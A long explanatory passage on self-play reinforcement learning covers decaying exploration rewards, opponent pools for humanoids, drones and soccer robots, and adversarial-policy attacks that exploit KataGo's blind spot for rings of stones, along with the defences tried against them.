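An untrained kicker almost never scores by accident, so a reward for winning alone gives it nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added an exploration reward at every step and removed it gradually:

r_t = α · s_t + (1 − α) · [t = T] · R

Here s_t is the exploration reward, R is the result of the contest, and the bracket equals 1 at the final step T and 0 before it. The factor α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 500 iterations, or 1,000 for Kick and Defend. This period is about 10–15% of a typical run, and 500 iterations amount to 205 million steps. Halfway through, a win adds 500 and the exploration reward has half its initial weight.

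The exploration reward combined standard terms for learning to walk, such as forward speed, a bonus for staying upright, and penalties for effort and hard impacts, with simple terms such as distance to the goal. The humanoid's upright bonus was 5 per step, so 200 steps of standing earned 1,000 before discounting, as much as winning a contest.

When Bansal and colleagues left the exploration reward in place for the whole run, sumo agents learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. The goalkeeper learned to stay upright without defending, and the kicker carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. In tests of 800 games, agents whose exploration reward faded out during training clearly beat these agents in both contests. Agents trained without any exploration reward failed to learn.

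Later projects have also used decaying rewards. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a robot version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnets under the board to move strikers and try to hit a ball into the opponent's goal. In early experiments, rewarding only goals produced passive play, so they added exponentially decaying rewards for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal. Agents trained this way reached an Elo rating of about 1,283, against 1,240 for agents rewarded only for goals, a gap that corresponds to winning about 56% of games.

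### Old opponents for ants and humanoids

When two ants in Run to Goal trained against each other's newest versions, one became better early and the other never recovered, much as in Sims's one-sided run. Training was more stable when each ant instead faced random older versions of its opponent.

Bansal and colleagues then compared four widths of the recent window in Sumo, from latest-only self-play (δ = 1) to the whole history (δ = 0). They trained one agent with each width and had the four play one another. Starting at iteration 3,000, they tested 30 snapshots spaced 100 iterations apart and computed each win rate from 800 games. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining games were draws.

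| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent won the fewest games with both the ant and the humanoid body, but the best rule for choosing opponents depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a useful opponent, whereas an untrained humanoid cannot stand and loses within a few steps. Games against early humanoids would then be wasted.

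They did not test this explanation, and it may be incomplete. At iteration 4,000, only an eighth of the whole-history opponents come from the first 500 iterations, when the humanoids were still learning to stand with the help of the exploration reward. Either the humanoids stayed poor opponents for much longer, or something else also hurt the whole-history rule. The results also don't show how much a rule's performance varies between training runs.

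After long training, the agents also fitted their play to one opponent and did worse against agents trained from a different random start. To counter this, Bansal and colleagues trained three policies together, each facing current and past versions of all three. They matched the best of these against the best of three policies trained separately by ordinary self-play. The humanoid trained in the group won significantly more often, while the two ants were about equal, perhaps because ants behave similarly in every run. Even so, researchers later trained adversarial policies that beat the published agents.

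Randomness in the surroundings, like the rewards, had to be changed gradually. When the ball's position was fixed, the kicker learned to kick only from that position. When the ball and the players were placed widely at random from the start of training, it did not learn to kick at all. Starting with a little variation and gradually increasing it solved both problems.

### Wrestlers in the wind

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether skills learned in Sumo carried over when there was no opponent. They exposed the humanoid wrestler to gusts of wind, which it had never experienced, and set the inputs that normally described the opponent to zero. A gust struck every 50 steps and lost a tenth of its force at each step in between. They compared the wrestler with a humanoid that had learned to walk alone. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, and the table gives the average number of steps before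 a fall over 200 episodes.

| Force of the gust | Wrestler | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted about twice as long as the walker in moderate wind, though its advantage shrank as the gusts grew stronger. Competition therefore taught it balance that was useful outside the contest. This doesn't establish that competition is the best way to teach balance, because the walker was trained to move forward, without any pushes. A humanoid trained alone with random pushes would have been a fairer comparison, but Bansal and colleagues did not include one.

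### From simulated teams to soccer robots

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained teams of two through competition in simulated soccer, without using physical robots. Each player was a sphere with two fixed arms that could only accelerate, turn and jump, which avoided most of the difficulty of controlling a body.

The opponents were still learning rather than frozen copies. Thirty-two agents learned independently, and each match drew four of them at random as teammates and opponents. Each agent appeared in only about 10% of any other agent's matches, so its changes had a limited effect on the rest. The critics saw only their own agent's observations but had a memory, which let them estimate the other players' strength from their behaviour. With this memory, agents matched a set of reference teams after 22 billion steps instead of 35 billion.

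Liu and colleagues used evolution, rather than a fixed timetable, to adjust the extra rewards. An agent whose expected win rate against another fell below 47% could be replaced by a copy of the stronger one with slightly altered settings, including the weights on its rewards. The weight on running towards the ball soon fell, and the players stopped crowding around the ball. Passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over the same distance. In a test with a teammate on one side or the other, an early agent completed 0 passes to one side and 31 to the other over 100 episodes, while a later agent completed 76 and 56.

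Liu and colleagues also found a cycle among their reference teams. Team A avoided defeat in 59.7% of its games against B, B in 71.1% against C, and C in 65.3% against A. Elo rated B highest of the ten teams and A fifth, so the ratings wrongly predicted that B would beat A.

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science Robotics*, 2024) describes real humanoid robots that play soccer one against one. The robots are 51 cm tall, have 20 joints and play on a pitch of five metres by four.

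Haarnoja and colleagues trained robots to play soccer in two stages because self-play alone did not teach them to play. When the robots trained from scratch with a reward only for goals, they learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. With extra rewards for walking and a penalty for lying down, they learned to get up and then stood still. In the first stage, one policy therefore learned to get up from the ground, guided by a few hand-designed poses, and another learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately. In the second stage, a single new policy learned to imitate whichever skill suited its situation while playing against earlier versions of itself. Once its expected return passed a set threshold, it was no longer trained to imitate, so it could improve on both skills.

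The opponent pool held an untrained agent and the first quarter of the saved versions, each equally likely. Drawing from all saved versions made training less stable and the final players worse. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute the gain from the smaller pool to its opponents improving more slowly, which made learning more stable. The result looks like the reverse of the Sumo result for humanoids, where dropping the oldest half helped. This may be because Haarnoja's early versions already had skills to imitate and so were useful opponents, whereas Bansal's early humanoids had to learn to stand first.

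They also told the critic, but not the policy, which opponent the agent faced, because the value of a position depends on the opponent's ability. In a further test, they trained agents directly against the six opponents used for evaluation. These agents did slightly worse against those six than the self-play agents, which had not trained against them.

The self-play agents learned to place themselves between their own goal and an opponent with the ball. In all ten trials with the opponent in possession, the robot moved to block the shot before approaching the ball. When the opponent was elsewhere, it went straight to the ball.

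### Skills before contact

In boxing, the opponent's blows make falling even more likely. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Unitree G1 humanoids, which have 29 joints, and reports that when self-play controlled the joints directly, the robots fell over before developing any tactics. The team trained a controller to reproduce about 30 minutes of recorded motion from professional boxers, including mirrored copies, then compressed these movements into a small set of numbers. A boxing policy outputs these numbers, and a fixed network turns them into joint positions, so nearly everything the policy can try is a plausible movement.

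In *RoboStriker* (2026), the policy first practised hitting an opponent that stood still, then learned by neural fictitious self-play, which trains mostly against an average of past behaviour. The first version of the paper reports win rates over 20 bouts that separate the effects of these two steps. In these bouts, basic skills mattered much more than the choice of opponents. Self-play against only the latest version of the policy won 95% of the time with the practice stage against the same method without it. Ordinary fictitious self-play beat latest-only self-play 62% of the time, which is only about one standard error above an even score, and the full method beat latest-only self-play 76% of the time.

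Racing drones need similar preparation. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) began training with opponents that a drone could neither see nor hit, so that it first learned to fly the course. The gates started at twice their real size and shrank during training. The opponents became visible and solid later.

### Choosing opponents for drones

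Geles and colleagues drew the opponents from the learner's own past checkpoints in 75% of cases and from a fixed league of 20 policies in the other 25%. Checkpoint k had a probability proportional to k^0.9, so once there were 55 checkpoints, the newest was about 37 times as likely to be chosen as the oldest. Four of the league policies had learned to fly fast alone and ignored other drones, and the other sixteen came from a run in which four agents had learned together.

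That run is a clear example of what goes wrong when a few agents that are still learning train only with one another. The four agents almost never collided because they had settled on compatible racing lines. When each policy raced against copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the race on average. Single-agent policies did worse still, because four copies chose the same line and collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

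In 64,000 simulated races with mixed opponents, the league method completed the most races and averaged 4.96 seconds per lap. Self-play against past checkpoints alone averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of its races. Single-agent policies were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds, and took the most first places, but they crashed in most races.

Ramachandran and colleagues also favoured recent opponents in their tabletop game, reducing an opponent's weight by 10% for each step back in the pool. In a large pool, the newest checkpoint would play about a tenth of the games. Choosing opponents uniformly worked about as well, but always playing the best opponent made training unstable. They attribute this instability to a lack of variety.

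In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of opponent-selection rules for drones. A pursuer tries to keep an evader within three metres and inside a 60-degree field of view, while the evader tries to escape. They trained both roles against the latest opponent, against frozen checkpoints chosen uniformly at random, and against frozen checkpoints chosen by PFSP. Each role trained for about 3.9 billion steps under every rule.

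The latest-only pursuers and evaders had the best average results when the learned policies played one another, but they got worse against fixed opponents during training. The share of time the pursuer kept the evader from update 10,000 in view fell from 73% to 55% at update 20,000 and 54% at the end. In a second run it fell from 71% to 46% and then 43%. Against a simple scripted pursuer, the latest-only evader was in view 9.5% of the time at the start of training and 12.3% at the end. Evaders trained against the two kinds of pool were in view about 5–6% of the time against this pursuer.

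A similar pattern had appeared in AlphaStar, where training against only the latest opponent was fast but caused forgetting. The evidence from *AgilePE* is limited because each comparison uses only two training runs and the scripted pursuer was too weak to reveal clear differences between the evaders. But it shows why averaging results over learned opponents can hide a loss of skill.

### On real hardware

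Several of these projects ran their policies on robots:

| Project | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Small humanoids playing soccer | Scored in 29 of 50 trials that began on the ground, against 35 of 50 in simulation |
| Ramachandran and colleagues | Tabletop strikers | Won 1 of 10 games against a recreational player |
| Tang and colleagues | Two drones in a six-metre-wide arena | Ten flights without a crash; evader in view 64.1% of the time, against 63.8% in simulation |
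| Geles and colleagues | Up to four racing drones | Three laps in 16.1 seconds, against 17.1 for a five-time Swiss champion |
| Yin and colleagues | Unitree G1 humanoids, boxing | Learned policies ran on real robots |

The soccer robots walked at 0.57 metres per second, almost three times as fast as with the manufacturer's scripted controller (0.20). They also turned four times as fast and got up in 0.9 seconds instead of 2.5. We cannot attribute all of these gains to self-play, because the robots had learned to walk and get up before it began, and no test measured these speeds without the self-play stage.

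The champion drone pilot completed every solo run, but in one-on-one races he finished only 53% of the course on average, while the autonomous drone finished all of it. Geles and colleagues suggest that he took more risks when he was behind. The comparison is not quite equal, because the drones received every competitor's position and speed from a motion-capture system, while the pilot flew by video. The drones were less successful in simulated races with eight copies of the league policy, twice as many as in training, where they completed 56% of the race on average.

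The soccer players, drones and tabletop strikers trained only in simulation, so the quality of the simulator limited their performance on the hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues randomly varied friction, weight and delays and pushed the simulated robots during training. Without these variations, the real robots fell every step or two. Random variation was not enough for Ramachandran and colleagues, whose policies worked on the real table only after they trained a small network on recordings of the motors and added it to the simulator. Even then, the striker often moved in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres, which contributed to its nine losses. Tang and colleagues calibrated each drone with about 50 manual flights, then tried several policies before choosing one latest-only pair for the recorded flights.

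*X-Box* (2026) extends boxing to humanoids with different bodies. It trains opponents with policy-space response oracles, which add a new best response to a growing pool. In simulation, it reports a 97.6% win rate against the previous best method on four body types. On two types of real robot, the policies boxed without falling.

### Unequal roles and a game of tag

Unlike a symmetric game, pursuit can be much easier for one role than for the other. Before self-play, Tang and colleagues addressed this by training the two roles in turn, for 20,000 updates at a time. The first policy faced a scripted opponent, and each later policy faced the one before it. The researchers also made the evader's task easier at first by shifting the pursuer's field of view away from the evader, then moved the view back in steps.

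Hogg and colleagues faced the problem in a 2026 game of tag between simulated G1 humanoids. Evolved programs had already played tag in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994), but the humanoids also have to keep their balance. One network plays both roles and is told its role as an input. The pursuer wins by coming within half a metre of the evader, and the evader wins by lasting until time runs out. A tag gives the pursuer 5 points and takes 5 from the evader, while an agent that falls or leaves the arena loses 10.

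Pursuit was much easier to learn than evasion. Without a correction, the pursuer won consistently after several hundred rounds, leaving the evader with almost no useful feedback. Hogg and colleagues therefore adjusted how often the learner played each role, starting with an even split. After any round in which evaders won less than half the time, the learner's chance of playing evader rose by 5 percentage points. It fell again once evaders won at least half. This kept the two roles close enough in skill for both to keep learning.

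PFSP chose the opponents from a league of 32 checkpoints. Over 40,000 rounds and 3.9 billion steps, the learner developed lunges, dodges and dives. Its Elo rating rose sharply for about 5,000 rounds and then stayed near 1,200, but games between old and new checkpoints showed that play was still changing. The pursuer from round 19,000 beat earlier evaders more often than its predecessors had, and evaders from around rounds 12,000–16,000 and 39,000–43,000 improved against earlier pursuers.

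Hogg and colleagues interpret this as the two roles alternately gaining an advantage. The rating can miss such changes because it combines both roles. If a checkpoint's pursuer improves from winning 60% of games to 70% while its evader falls from 40% to 30%, its overall win rate stays at 50%. A flat rating with changing strategies could also mean that training was cycling through the same strategies, and the study has too little evidence to rule this out. It covers one training run and does not compare the result with humanoids trained by imitation or by detailed rewards.

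They also caution that some of the unusual movements may exploit errors in how the simulator handles contact, a danger Sims described in 1994. They did not try the policies on real robots. In such tests, two humanoids could collide at speed and be worn down by repeated falls, and each would have to track its opponent with its own sensors.

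## Can a self-play champion still be beaten?

Most self-play programs get their ratings from games against other versions of themselves. The public training run for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has produced more than 950 networks since 2020, and their ratings come from about 2.1 million games against one another. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects but caution that the ratings may still be "mildly inflated" because no outside program takes part.

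Timbers and colleagues point out that match results give only a relative ranking, which depends on who is in the pool. If every version of a program shares a weakness and none has learned to attack it, the weakness never affects a game or a rating. Adding one player that exploits it would barely change the rating. Suppose the newest network wins 90% of its games against the pool, and then one in a thousand of its games is against a new player that always beats it. Its win rate falls to 89.9%, a change of about two Elo points.

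### Training an opponent to find the weakness

Nobody can compute the worst-case opponent in Go, but researchers can still estimate exploitability from one side. They freeze a policy, which they call the victim, and train an adversarial policy whose only goal is to beat it. If π is the victim and μ′ is the adversary, then

v* − v(π, μ′) ≤ exploitability(π)

because the worst-case opponent does at least as well against π as μ′ does. A successful attack therefore proves that exploitability is at least a certain size. A failed attack proves nothing, because a better adversary might have succeeded.

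Approximate best response, a method from Timbers and colleagues, trains the adversary much as AlphaZero trains, with a tree search before every move. The main difference is that the search takes the opponent's moves from the frozen victim. They tested it on Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, which are small enough to compute the true best response. The trained adversaries won between 86% and 99.6% as much as the true best response.

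One victim was a simple actor-critic agent that had learned Leduc hold'em. A program close to equilibrium won 0.72 chips a game from it, while the trained adversary won about 2.2, averaged over both seats. An exact best response would have won 2.4, about as much as it would win against random play. An equilibrium strategy limits its own losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes, so a match against a near-perfect player can make a weak policy look much safer than it is.

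The method can also miss weaknesses. Against a poker policy that calls every bet, it found 69% of the available winnings, while an older method with built-in poker knowledge found 99%. In chess, Timbers and colleagues attacked their own replica of AlphaZero. The adversary learned to beat a version from early in training but not the later ones, probably because it lost every game against them and so had nothing to learn from. The replica could not beat the stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish, so the failed attack is little evidence of its robustness.

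### Winning by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked the simulated fighters and footballers that Bansal and colleagues had released. These agents had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against random older versions of their opponents, which was meant to make them robust. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It trained with PPO, received a reward only at the end of each contest, and could observe how the victim acted but not its weights.

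In You Shall Not Pass, where a blocker tries to stop a runner, the normal blocker won 47% of contests. An adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over too, without any contact between them. If the runner and its normal opponent had been at equilibrium, no other blocker could have won more than 47% against that runner, so the pair was at least 39 percentage points from equilibrium.

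In Sumo, a player who lies down loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of bouts against the other two, fewer than ordinary trained opponents won. Gleave and colleagues made this kind of attack easier by counting a fall without contact as a loss, whereas Bansal and colleagues had scored it as a draw.

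Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would confuse the victims, using one that moved at random and another that did not move. These opponents won less than 1% of contests in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to beat the victims in those games. In Kick and Defend, they won 30–50%.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent from the runner by fixing the inputs for the opponent's position at typical starting values. The masked runner did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of contests instead of 47%, but far better against the adversary, beating it in 99% of contests. The adversary's advantage therefore came from what the runner observed, not from physical interference.

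These results form a cycle. The adversary beats the runner, the runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary.

The attack worked much less well on the four-legged ants in Sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of their inputs. A victim receives 15 numbers about an ant opponent's joints and 24 about a humanoid's. Comparing two bodies is weak evidence for this, since ants are also harder to knock over.

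Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. When the runner trained only against the adversary, it lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training against both preserved more of that skill, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on both retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first. But they won by tripping the runner, so retraining had removed the easiest way to win.

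All these victims were clumsy by human standards, which left open whether much stronger policies would have the same problem.

### Attacking KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Its network had trained for more than 15,000 GPU days (days of work by one graphics processor), and it could compete with top professionals even without search. They assumed that an attacker could run the network on any position but could not read its weights, like someone who has a copy of a commercial program.

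The adversary used AlphaZero-style training with three changes:

- It played every game against a frozen KataGo, and learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
- Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Ordinary self-play search uses the learner's own network for both sides, which would predict the wrong replies here. The prediction was still imperfect, because it left out KataGo's search. Simulating that search as well would have multiplied the cost by the number of simulations KataGo ran per move.
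- It started with random weights and faced a sequence of harder victims. KataGo's developers publish its old checkpoints, so the adversary could begin with a weak one and move on whenever it won often enough. Later stages gave the victim more search.

The chess attack had failed because its adversary lost every game, and the sequence of victims addressed this problem. KataGo's training method also helped, because its networks learn to predict things like who will own each point on the board, so the adversary can learn even from games it loses.

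The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules for computer Go count an empty region as a player's territory only if it contains no enemy stones. Human players would normally agree that hopeless stones are dead and remove them before counting. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the rest of the board. KataGo passed as though it had already won, the adversary passed too, and most of KataGo's territory did not count because of the scattered stones.

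The adversary of Timbers and colleagues had beaten their AlphaZero replica in much the same way. According to Wang and colleagues, its final win rate was 90% against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move. KataGo had trained under the scoring rules by which it lost, so its defeats were more than a technicality. Wang and colleagues easily fixed the weakness by preventing KataGo from passing while a move could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

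### The ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched version of KataGo. The second adversary took 2,223 GPU days to train, about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and found a more serious weakness.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group. The group stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, and the opponent captures all of it by filling the last such point. The attack goes roughly as follows:

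1. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo does too little to save it.
4. The adversary fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures the whole of it, which decides the game.

For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it. A human would have noticed the danger much earlier. Tseng, McLean and colleagues write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that people can easily teach novices to defend against the attack.

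The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo network without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when the network used 4,096 visits, or search simulations, per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The unpatched program lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, an average result of −0.946 if a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The value of the game is 0 when the players take each colour equally often, so the unpatched program's exploitability is at least 0.946, out of a possible 1.

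Giving the champion more search lowered the adversary's win rate only slowly. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when the champion used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary's own search mattered less. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more did not help.

This adversary wins the large majority of its games against KataGo but loses easily to amateurs. A rating system would predict that KataGo beats the adversary easily, because KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs.

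Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing on an online Go server without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. The same method beat KataGo and another open program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo and FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent.

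These results limit the claim that a policy trained by self-play can cope with any opponent. KataGo generalised to human professionals and to programs it had not met in training, but those opponents all try to play good Go, so their games resemble the ones in its training data. The adversary steers the game into a kind of position that rarely comes up in self-play. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles among the strongest policies, and this cycle does not quite contradict it, because it runs through amateurs and an even weaker adversary. But it shows that a policy near the top can still lose to one lower down.

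### Why the ring goes unnoticed

According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer suggested that the program's convolutional network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for larger groups. Such a network passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer. If it adds up a group's empty points from stone to stone, it could go round a closed ring and count the same points again, making the ring look safer than it is.

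Self-play provides little training signal to correct such an error. Both sides use the same value estimates, so if the network rates a ring as safe, the attacking side also rates an attack as unlikely to work and plays elsewhere. The ring survives, which appears to confirm the estimate. Tesauro had worried about this kind of "self-consistent but non-optimal" play in the 1990s.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the problem inside KataGo's network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without. The network's activity was similar in both up to the 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few channels of the next layer. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels.

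### Repairing the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from ring positions. They later added positions found by online players, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but modified adversaries kept winning. The table lists attacks on KataGo networks and on two other defended programs.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
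|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
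| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2023 result comes from Wang and colleagues, and the later ones come from Tseng and colleagues. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the 27% figure. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks had more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network. The attacks still worked, but the drop from 65% to 27% shows that search had become a better defence.

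The gift attack relies on Go's rule against recreating an earlier whole-board position, not on rings. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rule makes that recapture illegal, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The attack needed only 6% as much compute as KataGo's training, but it weakened quickly as KataGo searched more.

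Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play. This resembles AlphaStar's use of exploiter agents in StarCraft. In each round, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against, at 256 visits per move. The ninth adversary used 26% as much compute as the final KataGo, but still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

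A separate adversary, which had never met any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits using less than 5% of the victim's compute. At 4,096 visits it won 4%. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more, but had not taught it to recognise rings in general. The rings in the successful attacks varied in size, position and the stones inside them, differences that matter little to a human player.

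Replacing the convolutional network with a different design has not removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other. It reached about the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. However, it lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack, and the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. *ResTNet* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer designs and reports that a ring adversary's success rate fell significantly from 70.44%. According to Tseng and colleagues, that network is more robust but still vulnerable to some ring positions.

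Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play itself, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives the learner little incentive to explore. The evidence doesn't settle this, since all the programs they discuss also use tree search and deep networks, and a much larger transformer might do better.

### Go programs in 2026

After those tests, KataGo's developers released its first official version with transformer networks on 29 July 2026. They described the networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and began using them for self-play on 25 August. Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks yet. Given the results for the earlier vision transformer, the new design alone is no reason to expect them to be safe from attack.

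*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, proposes a way to look for weaknesses using less compute. Its method, MADRID, searches for situations in which a policy plays badly and keeps a varied collection of them. It does not train an adversary and works with any kind of policy. Using less compute could matter for defence because, in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

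In a more traditional test in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after losing the first game. He received two extra stones in each game, which the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. The article adds that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented the result as a first, although Pelrine had been beating KataGo without a handicap by 2023.

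Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. In the third, he started about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5 after a game with little fighting, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). KataGo gained about 12 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. These numbers may overstate the gap, because a player with a large lead can give up points for safety, but they suggest that KataGo would still be the favourite in an even game. The match is little evidence of how exploitable KataGo is, because Shin won by protecting his lead and not by attacking a blind spot.

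### Is a frozen opponent a fair target?

One objection is that the adversary had an unrealistic advantage, because it trained against KataGo for thousands of GPU days while KataGo could not learn during the attack. The adversary does poorly without such practice. When Wang and colleagues tested it on programs it had not trained against, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

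But people transferred the strategy to other programs far better than the network did. Pelrine learned it from game records alone, and others used it to beat FineArt, whose code is not public. Gleave and colleagues also note that developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after testing it, because further training could introduce new faults.

A victim that kept learning might still resist attacks for longer. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, KataGo learned to resist each adversary with a small fraction of the compute used to train that adversary. They suggested defences that update the victim while an attacker is learning, but did not test any. KataGo's history is only partly encouraging, because its developers repeatedly added known attacks to its training but researchers kept finding variants that worked.

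### Does self-play remove the easy exploits?

Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have found any exploit that was easy to discover, and some evidence supports this. Thousands of people had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. After they blocked the passing trick, the next attack took about 109 times as much compute.

Finding the passing trick did not require training, however. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple handwritten strategies. Most failed, but one, playing White, won almost half its games against the unpatched network. Self-play therefore removes the exploits that a copy of the program would try, but these are not always the easiest for someone else to find.

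### Is perfect play the only safe play?

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program will play it perfectly, and every imperfect program loses to some opponent. One objection is that proving KataGo exploitable is therefore uninteresting. This objection holds for exploitability as a single number, which can hide large differences in strength.

Tseng and colleagues therefore use standards that a program could meet without perfect play. A program is "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not make. Training an adversary against it should also take a lot of compute, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

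KataGo fails the human standard, since amateurs do not lose their rings of stones to the adversary, but it has improved on the other two. The 2022 network lost 72% of games even with 10 million visits per move, while the December 2023 network lost 27% with 65,536 visits. The May 2024 network lost 56% of games to a later attack, which shows how much these figures depend on the adversary researchers train.

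Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest that other training methods might do better, including policy-space response oracles and the regularised method behind DeepNash, but neither group tested them in Go. Training best responses to every new version of the agent would mean running an attack like theirs inside the training loop, and their attack on KataGo used 14% as much compute as training KataGo did.

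## What happens when the game is not a two-player contest?

KataGo can be far from perfect play, but an equilibrium is still the right target in Go because it protects its player against any opponent. Equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are also interchangeable. If player 1 and player 2 come from separate training runs that reached different equilibria, player 1's policy guarantees it at least v*, and player 2's policy holds player 1 to at most v*. The result is therefore exactly v*, and the two policies form an equilibrium even though they were trained separately.

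These properties no longer hold when players share goals, or when a game has more than two players, even if it is still zero-sum. Suppose A, B and C each put one chip in a pot and secretly name one of the others. Two players who name each other split the pot, and if nobody matches, everyone gets their chip back. If A and B name each other, each gains half a chip and C loses one. No player can do better by changing only their own choice, so this is an equilibrium. Self-play might settle on this alliance in one run and on an alliance of B and C in another. If A from the first run then plays with B and C from the second, A still names B, but B names C, so A loses its chip.

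*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows that self-play keeps some of its guarantees in games that nearly break down into separate two-player contests between each pair of players. The chip game does not break down this way, because what A earns by naming B depends on whether B chooses A or C.

### Two levers

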